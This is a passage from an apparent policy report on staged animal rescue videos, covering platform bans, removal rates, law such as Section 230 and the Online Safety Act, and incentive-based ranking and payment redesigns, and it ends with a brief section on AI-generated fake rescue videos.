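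| Share of staged rescues the classifier misses, each quarter | Up by ten percentage points | The measurement team updates the classifier and reruns it on stored uploads. |
| Report from a vet, the police or a local group | One credible case | An animal welfare specialist preserves the video, account and payment records and contacts the local police within a day. |

Pinterest already does something like what the first row describes for other kinds of content. When prevalence changes by more than a set amount in a week, its system alerts a named member of staff. Specialists then recheck the items that affected the estimate most before anyone accepts the change as real.

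The people who set and check the thresholds shouldn't report to the team whose targets depend on engagement. If the head of ranking keeps a change that has crossed a threshold, they should have to explain why in writing to an executive who can overrule them.

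## Do takedowns, bans and prosecutions stop production?

Platforms and governments have mostly dealt with staged rescues case by case, by removing videos, closing accounts and occasionally arresting someone. By then the animal has already suffered, so these measures protect animals only if they discourage people from making more videos.

### What the platforms forbid

YouTube announced a ban on staged rescues in March 2021. Its head of trust and safety, Colin Goulding, was responding to what the company called a "disturbing trend", according to VegNews' *YouTube bans fake animal rescue exploitation videos*. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* now prohibit any staged rescue that puts the animal in a harmful situation. A first breach usually brings a warning with no penalty. YouTube may close a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days, and it can close one immediately for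 severe abuse or if the channel is dedicated to breaking the rule.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in early 2023. Its *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy generally allows fictional or staged scenes of harm to animals, but it prohibits fake rescues unless someone posts them to condemn them or raise awareness. Its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy allows footage of a person kicking or drowning an animal, but only for adults and behind a warning screen. Much therefore depends on what the reviewer thinks the video shows. A reviewer who recognises a staged rescue should remove it, one who sees only rough handling may add a warning, and one who believes the rescue is real will probably do nothing.

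TikTok expanded its rules on animal abuse in April 2023 after talks with the campaign coalition SMACC, according to O'Brien (2023), writing in *Progress* for the coalition's parent network. A later version of the rules, archived by ConductAtlas, has a single line against content that shows or promotes animal abuse, cruelty, neglect or exploitation. TikTok's *Animal welfare* page counts distressing an animal for entertainment as abuse, a definition that would cover staged rescues but doesn't mention them. TikTok was due to introduce new guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

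### YouTube after the ban

Staged rescues kept appearing on YouTube after the announcement. World Animal Protection found 47 new ones in the next ten weeks. They came from only 15 channels, which had 2.7 million subscribers between them, and YouTube could have checked that many channels by hand.

In May 2021 Lady Freethinker reported ten staged rescue videos through YouTube's reporting tool, each on a different channel. All ten were still up in mid-June. National Geographic then reported ten videos for a story, and YouTube removed nine, including three that Lady Freethinker had reported, according to Countering Crime's *Facebook Breaks Its Own Rules On Animal Cruelty and Trading*. Presumably those three had broken the rules all along, and YouTube acted after a well-known magazine reported them.

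SMACC ran a larger test that August with 60 videos of various kinds of cruelty: 41 on YouTube, 11 on TikTok and eight on Facebook. About two weeks later, 58 were still up, seven of them with a graphic content warning. Keeling (2021) reports in *Social media platforms under fire for hosting horrific and rampant animal abuse* that after the coalition published its report, YouTube closed two channels, removed 17 videos and put an age limit on three more.

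Later evidence is patchier. In 2023, Khatsenkova wrote in *Fake animal rescue videos are a money-making scam, say campaigners* that creators had posted more than a hundred staged rescues since the ban. EcoWatch had already published that figure in 2021, so it doesn't show what happened between 2021 and 2023. Lady Freethinker provides better evidence, having logged 56 apparent staged rescues on YouTube in 2026. In RSPCA Australia's podcast *Animals on Social Media* (2026), Nicola O'Brien of SMACC said the coalition was still finding "lots of fake rescue content" on some of the biggest platforms.

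The ban didn't end staged rescues on YouTube. It may have reduced them, perhaps by a lot, but nobody outside the company can tell because no one published how common they were before or after it.

### How many reported links come down

Platforms seem to remove roughly a third of cruelty content within months when people report it through the ordinary tools. Born Free's *New data highlights scale of online animal cruelty* gives that figure for links reported in 2024. World Animal Protection's *Animal Suffering* reports that Meta had removed 36.3% of a separate sample of 1,133 Facebook and Instagram links. Both figures come from campaign groups and cover every kind of cruelty.

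Reports through special channels lead to removal much more often. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, says platforms took down 84% of the animal abuse its reporting service escalated to them in late 2023. Most of that was monkey abuse, and the service probably passed on clear cases, so the gap between 84% and a third isn't entirely due to who made the report.

Of the 2,341 links in Lady Freethinker's 2025 report, 1,744 (just under 75%) were still active when the group analysed them. (A petition by the group, Heatley (2026), in *SIGN*, gave this as "more than 75%".) When researchers checked again for the 2026 report, 1,609 of the 2,341 links (69%) were gone. Of the 1,657 links in the 2026 report, 1,123 (68%) were inactive by 18 September.

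These rates are weak evidence of what platforms do unprompted, because Lady Freethinker had sent 989 links directly to Meta: 329 in March 2026, 296 in July and 364 in August. The group says it is unclear how many Meta would have removed otherwise.

As a rough calculation, if all 660 links from July and August were on the 2026 list and all of them came down, then 463 of the other 997 links also went inactive. That is 46%, compared with 68% of all the links. Even 46% may overstate unprompted enforcement, because Meta also used the group's reports to find related accounts, and creators may have deleted some of the videos themselves.

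Staged rescues made up only 188 of the 1,657 links. They are harder to recognise than monkey torture or a dogfight, so their removal rate could well be lower.

### Two large removals

The largest known action against sham rescues took place on TikTok. In mid-2025 a member of the SMACC coalition noticed a pattern among Ugandan rescue accounts, which it believed were staging injuries and using the same animals on several profiles. Ugandan groups and witnesses helped collect evidence, which SMACC gave to its contact at TikTok. SMACC also flagged the accounts through a tool that TikTok reserves for authorised partners, government agencies and police. TikTok removed more than 416 accounts, according to Asia for Animals' *When Online "Rescues" Are Actually Scams* (December 2025).

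This took about five months from the first alert and depended on people in Uganda who knew the places and the dogs. Asia for Animals warned that scammers adapt quickly and open new accounts. Five months later, a police raid on two shelters in Mityana showed that the dogs were still there too.

At the end of 2025, Lady Freethinker filed a shareholder proposal asking Meta to remove animal cruelty content and publish a report on its moderation. The group announced an agreement with Meta in April 2026 (date from Vázquez, 2026, *Inside Edition Features Lady Freethinker's Work Exposing Cruel Fake Animal Rescue Videos*). According to Lady Freethinker's *Hundreds of Abusive Posts Removed for Violating Meta's Policies*, Meta had removed hundreds of posts the group had reported to it, along with numerous related accounts. The two would also explore ways to stop such content before it is posted, including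 with AI.

In response, the group withdrew its proposal, so shareholders didn't vote on the public report. The announcement sets no targets or deadlines and doesn't mention ranking. Meta found that the posts broke its existing rules, which suggests that the problem was enforcement rather than a gap in the policy.

Other campaigners are less hopeful. SMACC's *Petition to End Online Animal Cruelty on Meta*, also from 2026, calls the company's progress "far too slow and inconsistent" and says Meta has not answered many of the coalition's questions and meeting requests. Lady Freethinker is a founding member of the coalition, so Meta may be cooperating with one group while neglecting its partners. Or Lady Freethinker and the coalition may have different ideas about how to get Meta to do more.

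### Why late removal deters so little

Suppose a video of a staged rescue would earn $200 if it were never taken down, and its daily earnings halve every two days. These numbers are invented, but many videos do get most of their views early.

| Platform removes the video after | Share of income already earned | Creator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29% | $59 |
| 2 days | 50% | $100 |
| 4 days | 75% | $150 |
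| 6 days | 88% | $175 |
| 10 days | 97% | $194 |

If the video cost $50 to make, removing it on day ten cuts the creator's profit from $150 to $144. The creator would lose money only if the platform removed it within about 20 hours.

That assumes the platform catches every staged rescue. If it catches a share p of them, and removes those after t days, then:

expected income per video = $200 × (1 − p × 2^(−t/2))

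Even if the platform removes every video it catches the moment it goes up (t = 0), it has to catch more than 75% of videos (p > 75%) before the average video earns less than it cost. If it catches half, the average video still brings in $100, twice what the creator spent on it.

Late removal takes away a larger share of the income from videos that keep earning for longer. If a video's daily earnings halved every 60 days, because people kept finding it through search, removal on day ten would leave the creator only 11% of the income. Speed also matters because rivals copy what they have seen do well. In the earlier seven-round example, only removals made before a video spread could hold the supply steady.

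Platforms can remove videos quickly. *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa for all kinds of violations in the last quarter of 2025, 98.4% of them within 24 hours of posting. That percentage covers only the videos TikTok removed, so it excludes any violations TikTok missed. If TikTok removed 1,000 staged rescues, 984 of them within a day, and missed another 1,000, the figure would still be 98.4%. TikTok probably misses staged rescues more often than other violations, because they look like acts of kindness.

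Removal could lead to more filming. A creator who loses a video that was still earning money may want to replace it, and that can mean putting another animal in danger. The same could happen if Meta met one of SMACC's demands and blocked re-uploads of known footage. Blocking makes sense because software can recognise a copy much more easily than staging, but someone who has been earning a living from a single clip might then film a new one. Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens, and it would matter less if the platform also closed the account.

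### Closing accounts and stopping the money

A creator who loses an account also loses the audience for future videos, so losing an account should deter more than losing one video. The 15 channels that World Animal Protection found averaged 180,000 subscribers, an audience that could take years to rebuild.

Under its ordinary rules, YouTube normally closes a channel after a warning and three strikes within 90 days. A channel that uploads two staged rescues a week posts about 26 in that time, so YouTube would have to catch four of them, or about 15%, to close it. If YouTube caught only 5%, the channel would get a warning and perhaps one strike. The power to close a channel dedicated to breaking the rule is therefore much more useful here, since many channels that stage rescues post little else.

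A ban is less of a setback for a creator who never relied on followers. A creator in Mityana who loses an account still has a phone and a shelter to film in. Closing a whole network of accounts at once, as TikTok did, is more disruptive, but creators can start again unless the platform can link new accounts to old ones, for example through payment details or the animals in the videos.

Withholding pay avoids the problem of late removal. If a platform pays creators a month in arrears and cancels payment for staged rescues, a creator caught on day ten loses all of the advertising income instead of 3%. SMACC asked platforms to stop paying for cruelty in 2021, and Google's *Animal cruelty* page shows that its policies for publishers include an animal cruelty category.

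The people who reward creators don't always seem to know what moderators know, or should know. In 2025 Meta gave a Creator Badge, meant to recognize quality, originality and integrity, to an account that posted videos of baby monkeys being choked and held under water, according to World Animal Protection's *Meta's platform enables and rewards monkey abusers despite policy violations*. Users had repeatedly reported the videos. To keep the badge, the account had to post at least one short video a week.

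Cancelling payments doesn't stop money from donors or sponsors. GoFundMe and PayPal are better placed to stop donations, because they handle the money and could hold it while they check a story. It is unclear how much either has done about sham rescues. They could pay the vet directly instead of the fundraiser. They could also check whether the same animal's picture appears in several appeals, which should have caught the many campaigns for Russet. Both measures would cause some trouble for honest rescuers, who may need cash that night or work where vets don't issue proper invoices.

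### Mistakes that hit honest rescuers

Stricter enforcement will mistakenly target some genuine rescues. In the earlier example of a warning sign, a platform that removed every video with the sign would take down two genuine rescue videos for each fake.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a platform closing a genuine rescuer's account as a fake, but Meta has made similar mistakes with other animal posts. Meta's *Posts with Puppies Seemingly for Sale Bundle* describes two posts the company removed under its rules on selling animals. Meta later decided that it had removed one, from a specialist dog breeder, in error, and restored it. Meta's software removed the other six days after it was posted. The user appealed, but Meta closed the appeal without reviewing it, according to the *Multiple Case Decision* of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation. A rescuer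 who relies on donations to pay for an operation might not be able to wait for a second appeal.

Takedowns can also affect campaigners, who show suffering in order to stop it. In 2021 SMACC asked platforms not to remove welfare groups' own footage. YouTube may allow such footage for educational purposes, but the explanation has to be in the video's images or sound, not just in the description. A small shelter could easily break this rule by posting raw footage of an injured dog.

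If platforms often penalize honest accounts by mistake, they also weaken the deterrent, because someone who might lose an account either way gains less by being honest. This is a reason for platforms to limit the reach of doubtful videos while someone checks them, and to remove videos only when the evidence is stronger.

### Cruelty law where the filming happens

Cruelty law applies to the person who hurt the animal, and nobody can escape a prison sentence by opening another account. But police first have to find out who made the video and where. This is fairly easy when a creator performs openly, like the YouTuber whom police in India arrested after he tied helium balloons to a pet dog to make it "fly". People who stage rescues are often more careful, and Lady Freethinker lists a masked, blurred or unseen rescuer as a warning sign of a staged rescue.

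The animal, the creator, the platform and the viewers can be in four different countries, which makes prosecution harder. British prosecutors have charged people in Britain for their part in the monkey-torture trade. World Animal Protection reports that one man got 20 months in prison for uploading videos to a Facebook group. This approach works because customers in that trade know they are paying for torture. Viewers of staged rescues have committed no crime, so a prosecutor usually has to find the person who filmed the video.

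The 15-year sentence in Virginia shows that courts can severely punish cruelty committed for donations. Few people, if any, seem to have been convicted for staged predator attacks, which are more common. The 2023 case in Mityana ended with a warning, and the trade continued. A severe but rare sentence may deter people less than a modest one they expect to receive.

Platforms could help by giving police the account and payment records. Taiwan's Animal Protection Act now requires platforms to cooperate with investigations into online cruelty, according to World Animal Protection.

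### Legal duties about videos

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lists animal cruelty as a priority offence, alongside terrorism and fraud. According to World Animal Protection, this means platforms must proactively detect such material and remove it swiftly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue.

This law is awkward to apply to staged rescues because it covers content that itself amounts to an offence. The offence here is causing an animal unnecessary suffering, which happens during filming rather than when the video is uploaded. A video that encourages other people to torture monkeys is a fairly clear case, but a staged rescue seems to encourage kindness. If the creator also asks for money to treat an injury he caused, fraud may be an easier charge to bring.

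The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to act promptly on those reports. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of global turnover. As with the British law, someone first has to recognise the video as illegal.

American law gives platforms much more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Lady Freethinker faced this obstacle when it sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in 2021. The group argued that YouTube had broken a promise in its terms to keep animal abuse off the site and had profited from advertisements beside abuse videos, some of which showed pythons attacking puppies. A California judge sided with Google in a tentative ruling in August 2022, according to The Star's *Google defeats lawsuit decrying animal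 abuse videos on YouTube* (2022).

The state's Court of Appeal agreed on 3 June 2024. In its view, all the claims were essentially about YouTube's decisions to publish or remove videos, which Section 230 protects. Calling the case a breach of contract didn't change that. The court said Section 230 might allow contract claims based on a personal, well-defined promise, but YouTube's general rules for users weren't such a promise.

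Eric Goldman, a law professor and strong supporter of Section 230, thinks the suit would have failed under contract law anyway (*YouTube Isn't Liable for User Uploads of Animal Abuse Videos*, 2024). He argues that content rules restrict what people may upload but don't promise viewers that they will never see banned material. On that view, outsiders have no right to make YouTube enforce its ban on staged rescues.

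### Legal duties about ranking

A platform could remove every reported staged rescue and still reward the next one. A few laws come closer to addressing that incentive because they deal with how platforms choose what to recommend.

Under the Online Safety Act, companies must consider their algorithms when they assess the risk that users will come across illegal content. In its codes, Ofcom also asks some higher-risk services to measure this risk when they test changes to a recommender system. But such a test measures what users see while it runs, so, like an ordinary A/B test, it would miss most of the effect on what creators produce.

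The Digital Services Act goes further, at least on paper. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their services create, including those caused by their recommender systems. Article 34 lists the risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections or public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being.

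The list doesn't mention animals. A regulator could act on staged rescues under the first item if the video or the fundraising breaks European or national law, or perhaps under the last if watching cruelty harms children. But an animal's own suffering doesn't seem to count as a systemic risk, so a platform could carry out a thorough assessment without considering whether its ranking leads people to hurt animals.

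In the United States, platforms' duties about design come mainly from lawsuits. Goldman sketches a suit that Lady Freethinker might have brought, in which it would have argued that YouTube's design encourages people to make and watch illegal animal abuse. He thinks such a claim should fail because it restates the old complaint that YouTube left videos up. That isn't quite right for staged rescues, because a plaintiff could object to how much weight YouTube's ranking gives to comments without asking YouTube to remove anything.

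Courts have been divided on claims of this kind. In a group of Los Angeles cases against social media companies, a judge let a negligence claim go ahead in 2023 because some of its theories fell outside Section 230 (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). In August 2024, a federal appeals court allowed claims that the developer of an app called YOLO had misled users but rejected claims of defective design, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case. Litigation over social media design has continued since then.

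A platform's own statements may be easier to challenge. In a suit over bitcoin scams on YouTube, a California appeals court accepted in March 2024 that a platform might lose its legal protection if its own actions made a scam look authentic. The court found the allegations too vague but let the plaintiffs try again, as internetcases' *Woz gets another (small) bite at the apple* explains. A donor who trusted a fake rescuer because of a badge from Meta might have a similar argument.

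Anyone who sues over ranking would also need to show that it injured them. The animal can't sue, so the plaintiff would probably be a cheated donor or a distressed viewer, and the court would be deciding about their loss. The plaintiff would then have to prove that a different ranking would have prevented that loss, which is the causal link with the least evidence.

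## Can ranking and payment be redesigned so that harm does not pay?

Platforms set their own ranking formulas and pay rates and change both often, so they can act without waiting for a court. Most redesigns that researchers have proposed or tested aim to give viewers better content. These redesigns help an animal only if they make the creator's reward depend on how he treated it, and few do.

### Asking viewers what they want

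The best-tested change is to rank partly by what people say they want to see. Facebook Reels does this with its survey-trained model, which modestly boosts well-matched videos. In a test with over 10 million users, Meta found that low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. "Integrity violations", presumably content that breaks Meta's rules, fell by only 0.34%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those produce an answer, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Data on clicks and watch time would outweigh so few answers, so the engineers train a separate part of the model on the answers and then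 adjust the main model towards its outputs. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, watch time rose by about half a percent, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% in one part and 1.1% in the other.

At that rate, a staged rescue with a million views would get fewer than 100 answers, most of them probably from people who believed it was real. Both companies also ran ordinary A/B tests, which can't measure how creators respond.

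What people say they want can differ a good deal from what they engage with. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the tweets the site's ranking had picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. The researchers then re-sorted the tweets by how much each user said they valued them. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's views.

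A platform can also rank posts by what they contain. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension reordered, removed or added posts, using language models to judge their content. On average across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

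The participants were far too small a part of any creator's audience to affect what creators made. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because creators would adapt to it. This could discourage staged animal rescues, but it could also encourage them, because two of the five rankings favoured posts that software scored highly for qualities such as compassion, and people who stage rescues work hard to look compassionate.

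Ranking by satisfaction or tone therefore mostly improves the viewer's experience. It would penalise clumsy fakes that annoy people, but convincing fakes might do better than they do now. Ranking by content could protect animals more directly if it favoured evidence about the animal, such as a named clinic, and somebody checked that evidence.

### Paying less for a crowded format

Platforms could also keep measuring how well content suits viewers but change how much creators earn for it. Under most current rules, creators earn more for content that suits viewers better, and their total earnings rise whenever any one of them improves their match. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* that any rule of this kind can draw too many creators to the same audience.

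Suppose there are ten creators and 20 viewers, and each viewer watches one video. Eleven viewers want the current trend, and the other nine each want something different. If all ten creators follow the trend, they get 1.1 viewers each. A creator who switched to a niche would get only one, so nobody switches, and nine viewers find nothing they like.

The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose is a "backward rewarding mechanism", in which a creator's reward depends only on their own match score and the scores of those ranked below them. In the simplest version, viewers pay attention to the top K videos, and a creator with one of those earns:

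reward = own score − score of the video ranked K + 1

Everyone else earns nothing. In the example, K is 1, so the top creator earns only their lead over the runner-up, and two equally good trend videos would both earn nothing. So one creator keeps making trend videos, the other nine move to the niches, and all 20 viewers get something they want.

A more general version gives each rank its own weight. If the weights match the attention viewers give each rank, any change that raises a creator's earnings after costs raises total welfare by the same amount. At least one equilibrium then has the highest possible welfare, although creators may get stuck in a worse one. So far, the researchers have tested these mechanisms only in simulations, using film ratings and invented users.

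Backward rewards could slow the copying that spreads staged rescues, because the hundredth video of a puppy in a drain would earn very little. But they would also pay creators to outdo each other. Suppose ten honest rescuers all score 0.8 with a viewer who watches one video. Each earns nothing, because the runner-up is just as good. If one of them stages something more dramatic and scores 0.9, he earns the 0.1 difference and the others still earn nothing.

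Welfare here means viewers' enjoyment minus creators' costs, so it leaves out the animal's suffering. If the platform charged creators for that suffering, it would count as one of their costs.

A later test on Instagram used a related idea rather than backward rewards themselves. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Meta, gave more weight to groups of users whose satisfaction was lagging. Instagram normally shows each user only the best-matched 1% of very new videos. The test relaxed this limit for those groups so that more creators would reach them and perhaps start catering to them.

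The researchers set up two sealed markets, each with 3% of users and 3% of creators, and ran them for three weeks. Under the new rule, likes per view rose by 1.13% and the number of topics the average user watched rose by 0.71%. The number of daily active creators rose by 0.17% among those with over 1,000 followers and 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the effect went from −0.2% in the first week to 0.48% in the third. Yao and colleagues think many creators made more videos for niche audiences, but better matching of the same kinds of videos to viewers could also explain the extra likes.

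*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives more evidence from Instagram that creators respond to traffic. Groups of creators post more often when the system sends them more viewers, and sending more viewers to popular creators often reduces engagement among less prominent ones. The details are confidential, but these findings suggest that reducing the reach of a suspect format would lead creators to make less of it, and that small creators could suffer from changes aimed at others.

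### Dropping creators who fall short

Platforms could also set a minimum standard and stop recommending anyone who falls below it. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues show why a platform might need such a standard even if it can measure quality perfectly.

In their model, a viewer arrives in each round and the platform picks a creator based on the quality of everyone's past work. That creator earns 1, but every creator bears the cost of the quality they produced. Good work today can therefore increase a creator's income only in later rounds, and creators value income less the later it arrives.

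Standard learning algorithms adjust their recommendations in small steps, so that one unusual round doesn't sway them too much, and the steps usually get smaller over time. One good video then barely improves a creator's chances, and making it isn't worth the effort. If the cost of a video is the square of its quality, the result is roughly:

quality ≤ η × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here η is the size of the learning step and δ is what income in the next round is worth compared with income now. If δ is 0.9, a step of 0.1 allows quality of up to 0.9, but a step of 0.01 allows only 0.09. A typical schedule makes the step ten times smaller when there are 100 times as many rounds, so effort falls towards zero.

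The remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator whose quality drops below a carefully set threshold. With ten equally good creators, each earns 0.1 per round on average. If δ is 0.9, the platform can demand work that costs a creator up to almost 0.09 per round. If it demanded work costing 0.095, a creator who complied would make a profit of 0.005 per round, for a discounted total of 0.05. A creator who did no work would earn 0.1 in the current round before the platform dropped him, so he would be better off not working.

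Hu and colleagues prove their results on punishment for a platform that sees the quality of every creator's work in every round. Quality in their model means value to viewers, so a staged rescue that viewers love would easily meet a quality standard. The platform could make the standard "no staged rescues" instead, but it would have to notice the staging, and the threat would deter mainly established channels, as with closing accounts.

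Their explanation for low effort is that slow learning weakens the reward for anything that raises a creator's future ranking, which in practice includes staging. If a platform made its system respond faster without being able to recognise staged rescues, it would also bring quicker rewards to people who stage them.

The best way to divide a fixed reward among ranked creators also depends on the platform's goal. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) shows that a platform that cares only about what viewers see should give everything to the top creator. A platform that cares about the average quality of all uploads should divide the reward equally among all but the last creator, provided that each improvement in quality takes more effort than the one before. The second goal is closer to what animals need, because a staged rescue hurts the animal even if nobody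 watches the video. But the result helps animals only if the measure of quality includes how creators treat them.

### Putting a price on staging

A penalty can depend directly on what the creator did to the animal. In the earlier examples, a unit of engagement cost 1 to produce honestly and 0.2 to produce by staging, so staging remains cheaper unless the expected penalty exceeds 0.8. If the platform catches one case in ten, the penalty for each unit has to exceed 8, which is eight times the cost of producing it honestly.

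Honest creators will sometimes pay the penalty by mistake, which makes honesty less attractive. The condition then becomes:

penalty > 0.8 ÷ (share of staged videos caught − share of honest videos wrongly penalised)

| Staged videos caught | Honest videos wrongly penalised | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 5% | 16 | 0.80 |
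| 50% | 1% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.09 |

In the third row, mistakes add 0.80 to an honest creator's cost of 1, which would probably drive many honest creators out. If the platform catches more fakes, it can use a much smaller penalty, so mistakes cost honest creators much less. In the clickbait model, raising the cost of tricks can lower quality, but only when viewers can see the tricks.

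A platform can't fine people the way a court can, so it has to take away something it controls. If a unit of engagement earns a creator 1.2, cancelling the pay for one staged video costs the creator only 1.2. To reach 8, the platform would have to cancel the pay for about seven videos of the same size. It could do this if it routinely held back several months' earnings, but a new account would have few earnings to withhold.

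Cancelling pay also leaves any income from sponsors and donors in place. The platform could therefore reduce the reach of videos that are likely to be staged, by adding a penalty to its ranking formula. In the first example, Video A, about the vet, scored 0.98 and Video B, the staged rescue, scored 1.88. Suppose software estimates a 5% chance that A is staged and a 30% chance that B is. A weight of −3.6 on that probability would bring both scores down to 0.80, and any heavier penalty would put A ahead. The platform wouldn't have to accuse anyone, and the penalty would apply before the video spread.

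The main objection is that a genuine rescue of a puppy from a drain looks much like Video B and would lose just as much reach. A platform could remove the penalty once the rescuer shows what happened. It should test the change in sealed markets first, because ranking changes can backfire, as the celebrity sleep reminders did.

Creators would also switch to formats that the software didn't recognise, and the platform wouldn't charge for a new format until reviewers had found enough examples to retrain the software. The platform could shorten that delay by also charging for signs common to many formats, such as the same account repeatedly coming across animals in danger.

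### Proof before payment

To penalize staged rescues, a platform has to identify them. If it instead pays only for rescues that creators can prove were genuine, most of the work of telling real rescues from staged ones shifts to the creators.

In the earlier takedown example, a staged video earned $200 and cost $50 to make, so the platform had to catch more than 75% of the fakes to make staging unprofitable. If it paid only after receiving proof, it would still have to refuse that many, but this is much easier because anyone who sends no proof gets no money. Suppose 15% of staged videos get through with false evidence. Staged videos would then earn an average of $30 each, $20 less than they cost to make. If genuine rescuers pass 90% of the time and spend $10 per video on paperwork, their average income per video falls from $200 to $170.

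There seems to be no published test of this approach for rescue videos, but platforms and donation services could ask for proof in several ways. The cheapest is to pay only organisations that someone has inspected. An approved local group could vouch for rescuers who work alone. Because a shelter can be a sham, as in Mityana, the inspector would have to make repeated, unannounced visits.

Delaying payment to creators for a month or two gives vets, neighbours and other rescuers time to object. Honest rescuers may need money for an operation sooner than that, but paying the clinic at once would solve this problem for most of them.

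Follow-up evidence helps the animal most. A vet could scan the animal's microchip when it arrives and again six weeks later, and the platform could release the money if the same animal had received proper care. This would give people a reason to treat an injured dog, whereas the appeals for Russet rewarded those who left him untreated. But a creator could still injure a dog, have it treated and collect the payment, so the vet would also need to record whether the injury matched the creator's story. The creator might also bribe the vet or forge the report.

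The closest theory is about discovering talented newcomers. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes giving every new creator a guaranteed number of early showings and a one-off bounty if enough of those showings succeed. The guaranteed showings matter because newcomers won't invest in quality if nobody is likely to see their work.

The bounty gives creators the most incentive to improve when the test is neither very easy nor very hard. Suppose a creator gets ten showings and could raise the chance that each succeeds from 50% to 60%. If the test requires at least six successes, the improvement raises the chance of passing from 38% to 63%, so a $100 bounty makes it worth about $26. If the test requires all ten, the improvement is worth about 50 cents, and if it requires only one, about 9 cents.

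Nguyen counts viewer engagement as success and assumes that creators can't manipulate it. A staged rescue would probably pass that test more easily than an honest one. A test for rescues would have to be about the animal, but the advice on difficulty still applies. If the platform demanded a full veterinary file for every kitten, few honest people would bother, and if it accepted a photograph, nearly every fake would pass.

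Even moderate demands are harder for small creators to meet. A large charity can spread the effort of paperwork over hundreds of videos, while a villager with one remarkable video can't. The platform could ask for proof only once a video had earned more than, say, $100, or when an account posted its third rescue. People who stage rescues would respond by splitting their videos among many accounts, so the platform would have to apply these limits across all the accounts it could link to one person.

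### What would make a platform pay for it

Companies mostly judge ranking changes by how much they increase viewing. Meta's *2026* (2026), a statement on how AI is driving its business, reports that ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025 raised views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7%. Using viewer surveys in ranking meets this standard because tests at Meta and Kuaishou increased engagement as well as satisfaction. A change that helps only animals will rarely increase engagement.

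It might not reduce viewing much either. In the earlier invented example, staged rescues made up 0.12% of all views. Even if a platform lost all those views and nobody watched anything else instead, the loss would be less than a fiftieth of the gain Meta reported from one quarter's improvements. A general change, such as giving comments less weight everywhere, could easily reduce viewing more. A 1% drop would be about eight times the total views of staged rescues in the example. This favours targeted measures, such as a charge on suspected staging or requiring proof before paying for rescue videos.

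The larger burdens for a platform are probably paying staff, handling appeals and angering honest rescuers, and it has little reason to accept them while the harm is invisible. Advertisers could put pressure on the platform, as they did on YouTube in the 2017 boycott, but only if they know the videos are staged. If regulators or large advertisers required platforms to publish an audited estimate of how common staged rescues are, they could compare platforms and reward those that improve.

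A platform that acts alone also risks sending creators to its rivals. The animals would be no better off if staged rescue videos earned as much elsewhere, and some honest rescuers might leave to avoid the paperwork. Platforms and donation services could avoid much of this by accepting the same proof, so that a rescuer who passed one inspection could earn money on all of them. Donation services have the best reason to start, since their customers are the people being cheated, and checking a few thousand appeals is much less work than checking every video.

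## Do generative AI systems create the same incentives?

The remedies discussed so far assume that somebody has to film an animal. Generative AI systems can produce text, images or video from a written request, so a creator can now post a rescue video in which neither the animal nor the rescuer exists. This could put people who stage rescues with real animals out of business, or it could give them a larger audience and make them harder to detect.

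Developers train some chatbots on users' approval, much as platforms rank videos by engagement, but it is usually the AI model that adapts to the reward, rather than an independent creator.

### Rescues with no animal in them

AI-made rescue videos already follow formulas. *Videos Of Rescued Dogs Don't Track With Reality* (2026), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a common one. A man and his dog wait in what looks like a New York subway station until the dog jumps onto the tracks for no obvious reason. The man jumps after it, and both get back just ahead of the train. Similar videos have appeared on X, TikTok and YouTube. In some, the rescuer is a station worker or, less often, a woman, and occasionally someone finds a dog chained to the tracks.

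Some of these videos contain obvious errors. In one, the gap between the platform and the moving train suddenly widens to let the man and dog through, and the man's face loses its features. But Lead Stories found that the near-identical storylines and camera angles were among the strongest signs that the videos were AI-generated. Repetition is also a warning sign of a staged rescue, so it can't distinguish a generated dog from a real one in danger.

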